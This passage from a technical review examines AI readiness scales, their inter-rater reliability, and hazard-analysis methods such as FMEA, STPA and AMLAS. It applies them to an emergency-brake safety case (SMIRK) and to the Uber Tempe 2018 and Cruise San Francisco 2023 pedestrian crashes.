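- whether it can obtain and share the data it needs
- whether it has qualified people to review the outputs and act on them
- whether there is money to maintain the system after the pilot
- whether the law allows this particular use

The assessors use the answers to decide whether the institution is ready for internal validation, a limited pilot or a wider launch, or not ready at all. They don't turn the answers into a score. Some gaps, such as an unresolved legal question about sharing data, may stop a project, while a shortage of trained operators may only limit it to a pilot.

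Legara and colleagues say that both projects stalled for institutional rather than technical reasons, which is only partly convincing. They also report holding back the photograph system because its training data covered too few kinds of school, and unrepresentative training data is a technical problem, whatever caused it. But the referral question is clearly institutional, because a more accurate model won't help children it already identifies correctly if the school has nobody to send them to. Legara and colleagues are clear that two cases from one school system don't validate the framework, and they want independent teams to try it in other countries and sectors.

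A project described in the NHS's *Shaping safer AI adoption* adds an earlier step by separating an organisation's readiness to deploy a technology from its readiness to decide, based on realistic local benefits and harms, whether it wants the technology.

### Whether raters agree

A grade is much less useful if a second assessor would have given a different one. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* (Souei, Ur Rehman and colleagues, 2026) graded 239 studies of AI for deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, mostly to treat Parkinson's disease. It adapted its levels from Lavin and colleagues. Two reviewers graded each study separately, chose the lower level when a study was unclear, and settled disagreements by discussion or by asking a senior colleague.

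The two reviewers put 86.2% of the studies at levels 2 to 4, and none at level 7 or above. This is believable, because only 14 of the studies had tested a model on patients from another institution. But the article doesn't report how often the reviewers agreed before discussing their ratings, and much of that agreement could be due to chance. Level 4 alone accounted for 65.7% of the studies, so two people assigning levels at random in the same proportions would both choose level 4 about 43% of the time.

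Reviewers in different fields may also mean different things by the same number. Souei and colleagues put a model tested on past patient records from one hospital at level 4. *Machine Learning for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Surgical Skill Assessment*, a review of AI for assessing surgeons, reserves level 4 for tests in a laboratory or simulation and puts models tested on clinical data at level 5. A hospital comparing two products graded on these scales could conclude that one is more mature when only the definitions differ.

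Some researchers have tried using language models to assess readiness, which is at least inexpensive enough to do on every project. Juan Betancourt and colleagues built an assistant that asks developers questions and estimates an ordinary TRL. According to Vasquez and colleagues, it matched the experts exactly on four of eight real prototypes and came within one level on three more. With only eight prototypes, the true rate of exact matches could plausibly be anywhere between about 16% and 84%.

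Vasquez and colleagues built a more elaborate grader called RAIL (Readiness Assessment via Independent LLM-experts). It uses their own scale, the Unified AI Readiness Level (AIRL), which combines the frameworks of Lavin and colleagues and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues with a third. Browne and colleagues use the same abbreviation for a different scale, the AI Readiness Level.

RAIL grades a project from a written description. One copy of a language model looks for the most realistic setting in which the project has worked and proposes a level from 1 to 9. Six other copies each look for one kind of weakness, in the project's specification, access to data, data quality, legal right to the data, expert knowledge or algorithm. Each returns a cap on the level, which is 9 if it finds no problem and 6 or 4 if it does. If it finds a problem, it must quote the passage that revealed it.

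Ordinary program code then takes the lowest of these numbers, including a cap of 7 if the product belongs to a regulated field and its description mentions no certification. Finally, another copy of the model reviews everything and can lower the result but not raise it. For an image-analysis model that one student had put online, for example, the first copy proposed a 7 but another returned a cap of 4, so the final grade was 4.

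Vasquez and colleagues tested RAIL on ten graduate theses. For comparison, they had a single copy of the same language model grade each thesis on three scales.

| Thesis | NASA levels, one copy | European Commission's AI levels, one copy | Unified scale, one copy | Unified scale, RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato detection | 4 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Online image analysis | 6 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 3D reconstruction of an object | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
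| Average of all ten | 4.7 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 4.5 |

Changing only the scale moved the tomato thesis's rating by three levels. On the Commission's levels, the model gave the reconstruction thesis a 7 because the reconstruction had worked with a real camera on a real object, even though its explanation included the fact that there was only one object. This is another example of the generality problem.

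No experts graded the theses, so nobody knows which column is right. Vasquez and colleagues think the Commission's levels came out too high, since student projects are rarely one step from deployment, and they leave a comparison with expert grades to future work. The test shows that RAIL gave the lowest grades on average and never graded a thesis higher than the single copy did on the same scale, but it doesn't show that RAIL's grades are more accurate.

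The design also has a flaw that would matter more outside a university. The six copies that look for weaknesses can cap a grade only when the description mentions one. The tomato thesis lost a level because its author wrote that the classes in the validation data were unbalanced, and without that sentence it would probably have kept its 5. A company with a contract at stake would soon learn to leave such sentences out. A program that only reads the description can't ask for the missing evidence or decline to give a grade, as GAO's assessors can.

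### Whether the scales prevent failures

None of these studies compares failure rates between projects that used a readiness scale and similar projects that didn't. Lavin and colleagues describe their own successes, and Souei and colleagues grade published papers without following what happened to the systems afterwards. A fair comparison would be hard to arrange, because teams that volunteer for ten rounds of review are probably already more careful than average.

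The case for the scales therefore depends on whether the individual steps make sense, and several do. A team that has to use real data at level 4 will find out sooner that its simulated data were too clean. Writing "same sensor only" on a card may stop a hospital from using the wrong scanner, and sending every retrained model back to level 7 catches at least the errors that show up on the golden dataset.

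All of this still depends on the team knowing what to test. At level 7, Lavin and colleagues require tests of the critical scenarios for each use, and expect those scenarios to come from a table of risks. But the table can only rank dangers somebody has already thought of, and the scale includes no method for finding others.

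## Hazard analysis of an emergency brake that relies on a neural network

Engineers use hazard analysis, a systematic search for hazards and their causes, to find dangers not yet listed in a table of risks. Most of the methods are older than neural networks, and they differ in what they are designed to find.

In this example, a car has an automatic emergency brake. A radar measures how far away an object is and how fast the gap is closing. If a collision is near, a neural network processes the camera image and outputs "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". If the output is "pedestrian", a controller applies the brakes. The driver is still in charge and can brake at any time.

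### Methods that look for broken parts

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list every part of the system and work out how each one can fail and what happens next. For the brake, the list might begin like this:

| Part | Failure | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | No signal | The car doesn't brake | Warn the driver |
| Camera | Mud on the lens | The network gets a useless image | Detect blank images and warn the driver |
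| Brake valve | Sticks | The car brakes weakly | Add a second valve |
| Network | Misses a pedestrian | The car doesn't brake | ? |

Engineers can act on the radar, camera and valve rows by looking up how often such parts fail and calculating how much a second valve would help. The last row only restates the problem because the network, like the camera on the garage door, can miss somebody while every part works.

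A fault tree works in the opposite direction. Engineers write the unwanted event at the top, such as "the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian", and work down through its possible causes. They join the causes with OR if any one is enough and with AND if all must happen together. Suppose the radar, the camera and the valve each have a one-in-a-million chance of being broken when the car meets a pedestrian. Any one of these failures is enough, so the chance of the top event is about three in a million. Adding a second valve that fails independently of the first would reduce it to about two in a million.

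If the network misses one pedestrian in a thousand, adding it to the tree raises the total from 3 to about 1,003 in a million, and the second valve hardly matters. A bigger problem is that nobody can be sure of the one-in-a-thousand figure. A network with fixed weights gives the same output every time it receives the same image, so its misses aren't random in the way that a valve's failures are. Chance determines which pedestrians the car meets and in what light, and the miss rate depends on both. It might be one in a thousand for adults at noon and one in ten for children at dusk, so no single number is right for the network's box in the tree.

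Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on a newer method, explain that the older methods can assign probabilities only to random failures, and that the failures of software and people aren't random. The older methods also miss accidents in which nothing fails. In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev airliner touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches in its landing gear did not register its weight. The software, designed to prevent pilots from using the thrust reversers in the air, therefore kept them locked. The pilots, expecting the reversers to deploy, increased engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment.

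### STPA in four steps

The newer method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It treats safety as a control problem, so analysts look for commands that are wrong for the situation, whether or not a part has broken. They follow four steps and can repeat them as the design changes.

They start by agreeing on the losses they want to prevent. For the brake, these are deaths and injuries among pedestrians, among the car's occupants and among people in other vehicles. Then they name the hazards, as states of the whole car. Two are enough here:

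- **H1:** the car is too close to a pedestrian to stop in time.
- **H2:** the car slows so abruptly that the traffic behind can't react.

Neither mentions the network. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming components at this stage, because analysts who begin with "the network misses a pedestrian" easily overlook the other ways a car can get too close to a pedestrian.

In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram in which commands point down and feedback points up. The driver is near the top, with the pedals and a switch that turns the automatic brake off. The automatic controller is below the driver, and it commands the brakes and gets feedback from the radar and the network. The manufacturer can go above the driver, because it sends software updates and receives complaints.

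Every controller acts on what Leveson and Thomas call a process model, its internal representation of the situation. The automatic controller's process model consists of little more than the time left before a collision and whether the object is a pedestrian. In the diagram, the network gives no commands but supplies half of this process model, so the controller can work exactly as its designers intended and still make the wrong decision. In this design, the driver has no display of what the network has detected and finds out about a missed detection only when the car fails to slow down.

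The third step is to take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA has four categories for this:

| Category | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The controller doesn't brake when a pedestrian is on a collision course and the driver isn't braking | H1 |
| Given | The controller brakes hard when the road ahead is clear and a lorry is close behind | H2 |
| Wrong time or order | The controller starts braking when the pedestrian is already closer than the stopping distance | H1 |
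| Wrong duration | The controller releases the brakes while the car is still moving towards the pedestrian | H1 |

Leveson and Thomas say that the four categories of mistake are provably complete. But each entry also needs a context, such as "when a lorry is close behind", and nobody can prove that the analysts have thought of every context. They might forget that a tow truck could be pulling the car with its front wheels on the road.

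Finally, the analysts look for scenarios that could lead to each unsafe action. The controller might not brake for a pedestrian because:

- The network outputs "no pedestrian" for someone behind a large umbrella.
- The controller waits for three detections in a row, and the pedestrian keeps disappearing behind parked cars.
- The driver's foot is resting on the accelerator, and the designers have programmed the controller to give way to the driver.
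- After complaints about needless braking, the manufacturer has raised the confidence score that a detection must reach.

They also consider cases where the controller gives the right command and it has too little effect, for example because the road is icy.

No part breaks in any of these scenarios, and only the one with the umbrella is purely a problem of the network's accuracy. A more accurate network wouldn't help a driver whose foot is on the accelerator. The best argument for using STPA on a system with a learned component is that a team concentrating on the network's error rate could easily miss the other scenarios.

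Each scenario leads to a requirement. For instance, the manufacturer must repeat its tests for missed pedestrians whenever it changes the confidence score. The umbrella scenario leads to a requirement for the network itself, which must detect every pedestrian on a collision course early enough for the car to stop. STPA doesn't identify which pedestrians the network will miss, and because it is a worst-case method, it doesn't estimate how often the network will miss them.

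### What "detect every pedestrian" leaves out

The next step is to build a safety case around the learned component's safety requirement. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), developed at the University of York, describes how to do this in six stages. The team defines what the component is responsible for, writes its requirements, collects the data, trains the model, tests it on data not used in training, and finally tests it inside the whole system. Each stage ends with a written argument for why its evidence is good enough.

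The guidance follows one requirement through several versions. The first, in everyday terms, requires the component to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres from the crossing. A detection network outputs boxes on an image, so the engineers rewrite the requirement in terms of boxes. Each box may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. The engineers then add numbers, such as an accuracy of at least 93%, and conditions, such as finding people in any pose and in a defined range of lighting.

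Each version is easier to test than the one before but loses some of the meaning. The 93% figure counts all errors equally, but Hawkins and colleagues note that misreading a 40 speed sign as a 70 is much more dangerous than misreading it as a 30. "Pedestrian" is also as hard to define as "person" was for the garage camera. The engineers can add wheelchair users and people in carnival costumes, but they will never know whether the list is complete.

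Hawkins and colleagues call the difference between what people intend and what they manage to write down a "semantic gap". The gap is wide here because the network takes over a judgement that drivers make without having to define it. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) cites a related observation by two other researchers that if someone could write a specification for the problem, they might not need machine learning.

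AMLAS narrows the gap by also setting requirements for the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For a car that drives at all hours, for example, the team would have to collect images in sunlight, under cloud, by headlight and under street lamps. AMLAS doesn't define how much risk is acceptable, so the team has to settle that beforehand for the car as a whole.

### SMIRK, a brake with a published safety case

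In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) took an emergency brake called SMIRK through all six stages and published the software, data and full safety case. SMIRK works like the brake above, but only in a driving simulator, and its makers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. Even so, the companies involved were highly reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability.

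The team deliberately kept the operational design domain small. SMIRK is for single-lane country roads with clear markings, in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h. The domain includes no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. The pedestrian must also be upright, which excludes anyone who has collapsed on the road. These limits make it manageable to require that SMIRK detect every pedestrian, but they do so by excluding some of the people who most need the brake.

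A workshop identified two hazards. In a "missed pedestrian", the car fails to brake for somebody, and in "ghost braking", it brakes for something that isn't a pedestrian. The team rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control because the driver can still brake, which assumes the driver is watching the road. The driver has no chance to counteract ghost braking.

The top requirement is that SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team derived two requirements for the learned part from this. It must identify pedestrians whenever a collision is less than four seconds away according to the radar, and it must reject any object that doesn't resemble the training data. At 70 km/h a car covers about 78 metres in four seconds, which is consistent with the 80-metre range in most of the numerical requirements.

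Some of the numbers have a weaker basis. The 93% accuracy target comes from an example requirement in the AMLAS guidance. The team checked that the figure worked for SMIRK in a feasibility study and in system tests, but didn't derive it from a tolerable number of deaths or injuries.

The simulator's catalogue had eight human figures, and the team had each one walk or run through 616 scenarios. The team trained the network on three figures: a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes and a woman in business-casual clothes. It held back a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker for the final test. It also used simple shapes as objects that should not trigger the brake. The training data contained cylinders, and the final test used cubes and pyramids. Engineers from a company that had no part in developing the network led the final test.

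To meet the second requirement, SMIRK checks for anomalies with a second network, called an autoencoder. The autoencoder compresses the part of the image around the detected object into 1,024 numbers and then tries to rebuild the picture from them. It rebuilds pictures well only when they resemble the training data. If the rebuilt picture differs too much from the original, SMIRK rejects the object and the car doesn't brake for it. The check was unreliable at close range, so the team turned it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

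The final test used 208,884 images. These are the results for the network alone and with the anomaly check:

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
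| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone produced too many false detections, but with the anomaly check it passed every line of the table. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. However, under the requirement behind the last line, no more than 1% of five-image runs may have two or more misses, and the team used a limit of 3% in the test report. SMIRK with the anomaly check fails the requirement as written.

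The check cut false detections from 330 to 23, but only about half of the 330 were pyramids. Most of the others were children whom the network had found but outlined with a box that overlapped too little with the correct one. Braking for them would have been right, so the number of errors in images is a poor guide to how often the car would do something dangerous.

### The construction worker

Within 50 metres, the anomaly check raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian from 165 to 2,927. The results for each figure show where the extra misses came from:

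| Figure in the final test | Missed by the network alone | Missed with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Boy | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

These counts cover all distances, and most of the failures to detect the boy happened when he was more than 80 metres away, outside the range of the requirements. The construction worker accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses, or 92%. The network detected the worker almost every time, but the anomaly check rejected many of those correct detections, most likely because no one in the training data wore similar clothes.

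All of the extra misses were within 50 metres. Each figure went through the same scenarios, so the worker appears in about a third of the images at that range, which gives a miss rate of about 8%, above the 7% limit. SMIRK still passes because the requirement averages over all the figures. Borg and colleagues did examine the group they considered most troublesome, but they chose the boy, whose miss rate within 50 metres was only 0.81%.

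With the check, the miss rate within 50 metres was 0.31% in the team's earlier test and 3.2% in the final test. Both tests used the same simulator, road, weather and software, but the final test used different figures and shapes. That change was enough to raise the rate tenfold, so the rate is too unstable to use in a fault tree.

It also reveals a flaw in the requirement to reject whatever doesn't resemble the training data. The system doesn't brake for anything it rejects. That makes sense for pyramids, but people on the road often look unlike the training data too, so a check meant to prevent H2 can cause H1. An analyst could have found this with STPA by asking why the controller might withhold the brakes after the network had correctly detected a pedestrian.

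The team then tested the whole car in the simulator. Six variables, such as the pedestrian's speed and starting point, gave 2,430 combinations, from which the team picked 25 scenarios intended to cover every pair of values. SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment in all 25, including the four with the construction worker. It also passed 13 tests with simple shapes, with no ghost braking, and passed again when the team repeated the scenarios with slightly altered numbers.

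Four successes with the worker are weak evidence that the brake is reliable, because a brake that failed in 8% of such encounters would still have about a 72% chance of passing all four tests.

The car hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 scenarios. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the brakes barely slowed the car. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before the impact. The network had detected both pedestrians immediately, so a perfect detector would not have prevented either collision.

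Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator bears little resemblance to a real road. Apart from drifting clouds, a scene contains only what somebody has scripted. SMIRK's safety case is still more useful than most because outsiders can check it. If it had given only averages, a reader could not have found the construction worker.

### Extending the search to training

The decisions that led to those misses were made during development, when somebody chose which figures to train on and where to set the anomaly threshold. An analysis of the car in operation doesn't cover those choices. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with learned components, most often vehicles. Only two of them modelled development as well as operation, and all 31 treated the network as a single box.

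Several researchers have tried to fill these gaps. One approach adapts HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry. In HAZOP, a team of experts combines each flow in a plant with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "part of". When they apply "less" to a flow of coolant, they ask what would happen if too little arrived, why that might occur and how to prevent it.

In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues extended this to a method called HILLS and tried it on an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock. HILLS has three levels, which cover the whole vehicle, the development of the network and the network's internal workings. On the top level, applying the guide word "no" to the camera data leads to the hazard of an erratic path, and one remedy is a second guidance system that uses sound. On the development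 level, the guide words have new meanings, with "less" referring to too little data and "part of" to an incomplete definition or setting. The analysts found, for example, that people who mislabel images can make the network less accurate, and that an attacker could tamper with the training data.

HILLS might have helped with SMIRK. A team that applied the guide word "less" to data collection would have had to ask which pedestrians were scarce in the training images, and a list of the eight figures would have shown that construction workers were missing altogether. But the team would still have needed that list, and although the simulator has a catalogue of everyone who can appear on its roads, no such catalogue exists for a real road.

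Qi, Dong and colleagues extended STPA to create DeepSTPA. It adds the developers to the control structure, so choosing the training settings becomes a control action that can be unsafe. It also divides the network into its layers. Their example is an emergency brake that learns by trial and error in simulation, where it earns a reward for good behaviour. One unsafe control action is leaving one of the brake's secondary goals out of the reward. Another, inside the network, is applying a filter so coarse that it discards too much of the image.

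Including the developers in the analysis is a clear improvement, since they make decisions that affect safety and an analyst can ask about those decisions. The benefit of analyzing individual layers is less obvious. At that level, Qi and colleagues derive requirements such as training on more varied data and balancing trying new actions with repeating successful ones. This is standard advice for training almost any network of this kind, and an engineer could have given it without a hazard analysis.

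Smith and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center and Oak Ridge National Laboratory classify how a learned component can contribute to a hazard. They ask whether its behaviour is what the developers expected from their tests and whether its output is accurate, which gives four "hazard contribution modes". In two of these, the output is accurate but still dangerous. For instance, a lane-keeping system might correctly measure the distance to old lane markings that no longer apply, and steer the car into the next lane.

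Another of their examples is a drone that has learned to avoid collisions by turning left, which usually works. When a piloted aircraft suddenly appears head-on, the rules of the air require both to turn right. If the drone turns left and the pilot turns right, they may collide.

FMEA tends to miss such cases because it looks for failures, and Smith and colleagues recommend using the two methods together. For the emergency brake, an accurate but hazardous output would be a correct detection that makes the car brake at full force in front of a lorry. A team that tracked only the network's accuracy would count this as a success. Smith and colleagues think developers can mostly prevent the kinds of behaviour classified as expected before release, whereas handling the unexpected kinds depends more on detecting trouble while the system is running and on other parts of the design that can intervene.

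Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tested whether STPA needs major changes for AI systems unrelated to cars. They applied it to three systems, including a program that predicts sepsis in premature babies and a text-to-image generator. The steps worked with a few adaptations, which they turned into a guideline for people without training in system safety. They did the analyses themselves, and four other people tried a draft of the guideline. This shows that STPA can be done on such systems, but not that newcomers would find the important hazards.

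### What the supplier doesn't know

STPA begins with the whole car, but the company that builds the detector may know little about the rest of it. Nouri, Berger and Törner (2023), in *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving*, interviewed 14 safety experts from the Swedish car industry, who had an average of 12 years' experience. Twelve said that carmakers and suppliers don't share full technical information, and twelve said that the supplier of a subsystem doesn't receive the definition of the complete function, without which it can't identify the hazards.

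Nouri and colleagues, two of whom work at Volvo Cars, propose a smaller version of STPA called Sub-STPA. The carmaker analyses the whole function and passes its requirements to the supplier, which applies STPA only to its own part. In their example of a camera system, this reduces the diagram from eight elements to two. They showed the experts both versions without saying which was the original, and 11 of the 14 recommended the smaller one for such a supplier.

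This shows that the experts found Sub-STPA practical, but nobody has yet compared the hazards it finds with those found by full STPA. Its narrower scope also gives up some of what makes STPA useful. A supplier that analyses only the camera and the network can't discover that pressing the accelerator cancels the braking. Only the carmaker can find that, but it may not know which pedestrians are missing from the supplier's training data, so Sub-STPA works only if the two companies share enough information.

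STPA can also miss hazards when several controllers act at once. Baumgart and Punnekkat, in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, applied it to driverless vehicles that carry stone in a quarry. A central computer directs the fleet, and a human operator can take over a single vehicle by remote control. Even in a simplified version of this handover, a first session found 15 unsafe control actions. In one, the computer releases a vehicle nobody has asked for, and the vehicle may then move with no one in control.

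But Baumgart and Punnekkat object that STPA examines one control action at a time, and so can't find dangers that come from a combination. For example, the driver may swerve just as the controller brakes. Each action could be safe by itself, but together they could make the car skid. They add a model of each machine's state, so that analysts can check whether the machines' representations of the situation agree.

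### Whether STPA finds more

Leveson and Thomas write that many evaluations have compared their method, STPA, with FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP and similar methods, and that in all of them STPA found every cause the others found and many more, at much lower cost. They add that in some cases the system had already had an accident the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found the cause.

STPA plausibly finds different things, because a method that examines commands will find accidents in which every part works, and methods that consider only broken parts will usually miss these. The rest of the claim needs more support than the handbook gives it. Leveson and Thomas developed STPA, and the handbook gives no figures for the comparisons and refers readers to presentations at workshops devoted to the method. A longer list of causes also isn't necessarily better, because some entries may be trivial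 or duplicates.

The comparison between STPA and DeepSTPA has similar weaknesses. Qi, Dong and colleagues rated STPA's coverage of hazards as partial and that of DeepSTPA, their own method, as comprehensive, based on how many control actions each could model. They didn't count how many real defects either method found. They also reported that DeepSTPA takes more time and is harder to carry out.

According to Nouri and colleagues, guidance from the engineering society SAE recommends fault trees or FMEA for the more detailed levels of a car's design, and another study of software safety found that STPA might not be enough there. For the emergency brake, this would mean using STPA to find the accelerator problem and FMEA to check that a stuck valve doesn't disable the brakes. Neither method would measure how often the system misses construction workers, which requires a test that includes them.

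A fairer trial would give separate teams the same unfamiliar system and the same number of days. Judges who didn't know which team had used which method would then compare the results with a list of known defects. The list should include some defects in the training data, since the older comparisons mostly concern systems that engineers had specified. The same trial design could test how well language models do the analysis. According to the survey by Qi, Dong and colleagues, the first attempt to use one for STPA was in 2023, with ChatGPT.

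## Two crashes in which no part had broken: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

Crash investigations are another check on hazard analysis because they show which dangers analysts needed to find beforehand. In Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023, automated cars hit pedestrians, and investigators found no failed hardware in either car. Both cars recorded enough data to reconstruct the last few seconds in detail.

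### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, more than 100 metres from the nearest crossing. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its reconstruction of the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

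Uber's system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", then predicted where it would go.

| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
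| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The radar first detected her when the car was about 107 metres away, travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). To predict an object's path, the system combined its earlier positions with a typical goal for its class. But whenever the system reclassified an object, it discarded the earlier positions. Two positions half a second apart can show that something is moving sideways, but after each reclassification the system had only one, so it relied on the typical goal. For a bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was to ride along the lane. The system assigned no goal to objects classed as "other", so it treated them as stationary.

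The system never classified her as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the system assigned no goal to pedestrians outside crosswalks. To predict that they would cross, it had to keep classifying them as pedestrians long enough to measure their movement.

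At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, she was directly ahead and the car had no room to steer around her, so the system began what Uber called action suppression. It withheld braking for one second while it checked whether the danger was real, unless the operator took over first. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The system did not warn the operator when the delay began.

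When it ended, the system could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. The design didn't allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe, so the system sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the 39 mph impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

Removing the delay alone would not have prevented the crash, because the system also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from NTSB's figures suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within that limit, it would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. Uber later removed the delay and raised the limit fourfold. The failure to brake in the four seconds before the 1.2-second mark mattered more, because ordinary braking could have stopped the car then. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, software from six months later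 recognised her 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brake whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with the factory brake switched on, varying how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the result is somewhat optimistic.

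### The operator as a safety measure

The design depended on an attentive operator. According to her phone records, the operator was streaming a television show throughout the drive. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds before the crash. In a test under the same street lighting, a police officer could see a pedestrian at the roadside from 194 metres away. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

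Uber had good reason to expect operators to be inattentive. In the 11 months before the crash, it had caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but managers rarely checked the videos unless somebody reported a problem. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one so that it could run more cars. It had no formal safety plan, no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

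An FMEA of the sensors would have missed most of this, but STPA would probably have flagged that the system withheld braking for one second after recognising an emergency. The analysts would then have asked what protected a pedestrian during that second. The control diagram would have shown that the operator received no alert and that nobody was monitoring the operator.

Uber had reason to expect pedestrians away from crossings before the crash. It trained its operators with motorised dummies that crossed the road in this way, and operators told NTSB that they routinely met such pedestrians during tests. The effect of discarding an object's history is harder to see on a diagram. But Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and searching the recordings for objects that kept changing class would probably have turned up some.

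Uber's concern about false alarms was also reasonable. After the crash, Uber reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so that result doesn't show that the delay was unnecessary at 45 mph.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, set off from a traffic light in San Francisco alongside a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. Beyond the junction, a woman crossing against a red signal walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres.

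Cruise (2024) published a law firm's investigation of its response to the San Francisco crash, along with a partly redacted technical review by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines and drew safety lessons that were outside the scope of both reports.

The robotaxi detected the woman long before the crash and tracked her correctly as she crossed. A learned component predicted she would be out of the robotaxi's lane in time, so the robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in the lane. Koopman argues that this may have broken a California law on approaching pedestrians in crosswalks. At 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan pointed to a collision, but the planning software checked only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own path.

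The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. The robotaxi tracked her only intermittently as she tumbled over the Nissan, and she landed about 6.5 metres ahead of it 0.78 seconds before impact. Its software sent a brake command 0.25 seconds before impact because something was occupying the road, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph.

Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. But by Exponent's own calculation, a braking command at 0.78 seconds would have prevented contact, and the robotaxi could have reacted to the Nissan's collision up to two seconds before that. These figures better support Koopman's conclusion that the impact was physically avoidable. A human driver would probably have hit her too, since people typically need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard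 at night.

The dragging is harder to excuse, and it resulted from several steps:

1. The collision detector registered an impact, then used the last tracking data to work out where it had happened.
2. The woman was too close to the car for the lidar to detect more than one raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The detector wrongly concluded that the impact was on the side.
3. For a frontal impact the design required an emergency stop. For this side impact it required the car to pull over in the outermost lane.
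4. The car was already in that lane, but somebody had mislabelled the lane's edge on its map, so the software rejected the position.
5. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car moved off again with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 mph.

A side camera showed her legs throughout. The system briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. The car stopped only because her body held back one of the wheels, and software that monitored the car for malfunctions registered the difference in wheel speeds and ordered a stop. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres.

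The mislabelled map is the closest thing to an ordinary fault in either crash. Exponent treated the map error as a contributing factor and the misread impact as the root cause. This seems right, because maps will always contain some errors, and a car shouldn't need a perfect map to avoid driving over somebody it has just hit.

### A rare accident and a common defect

The next day, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive and the chief operating officer decided that the data didn't justify a withdrawal, given the cars' overall record. The chief executive called the crash an extremely rare event.

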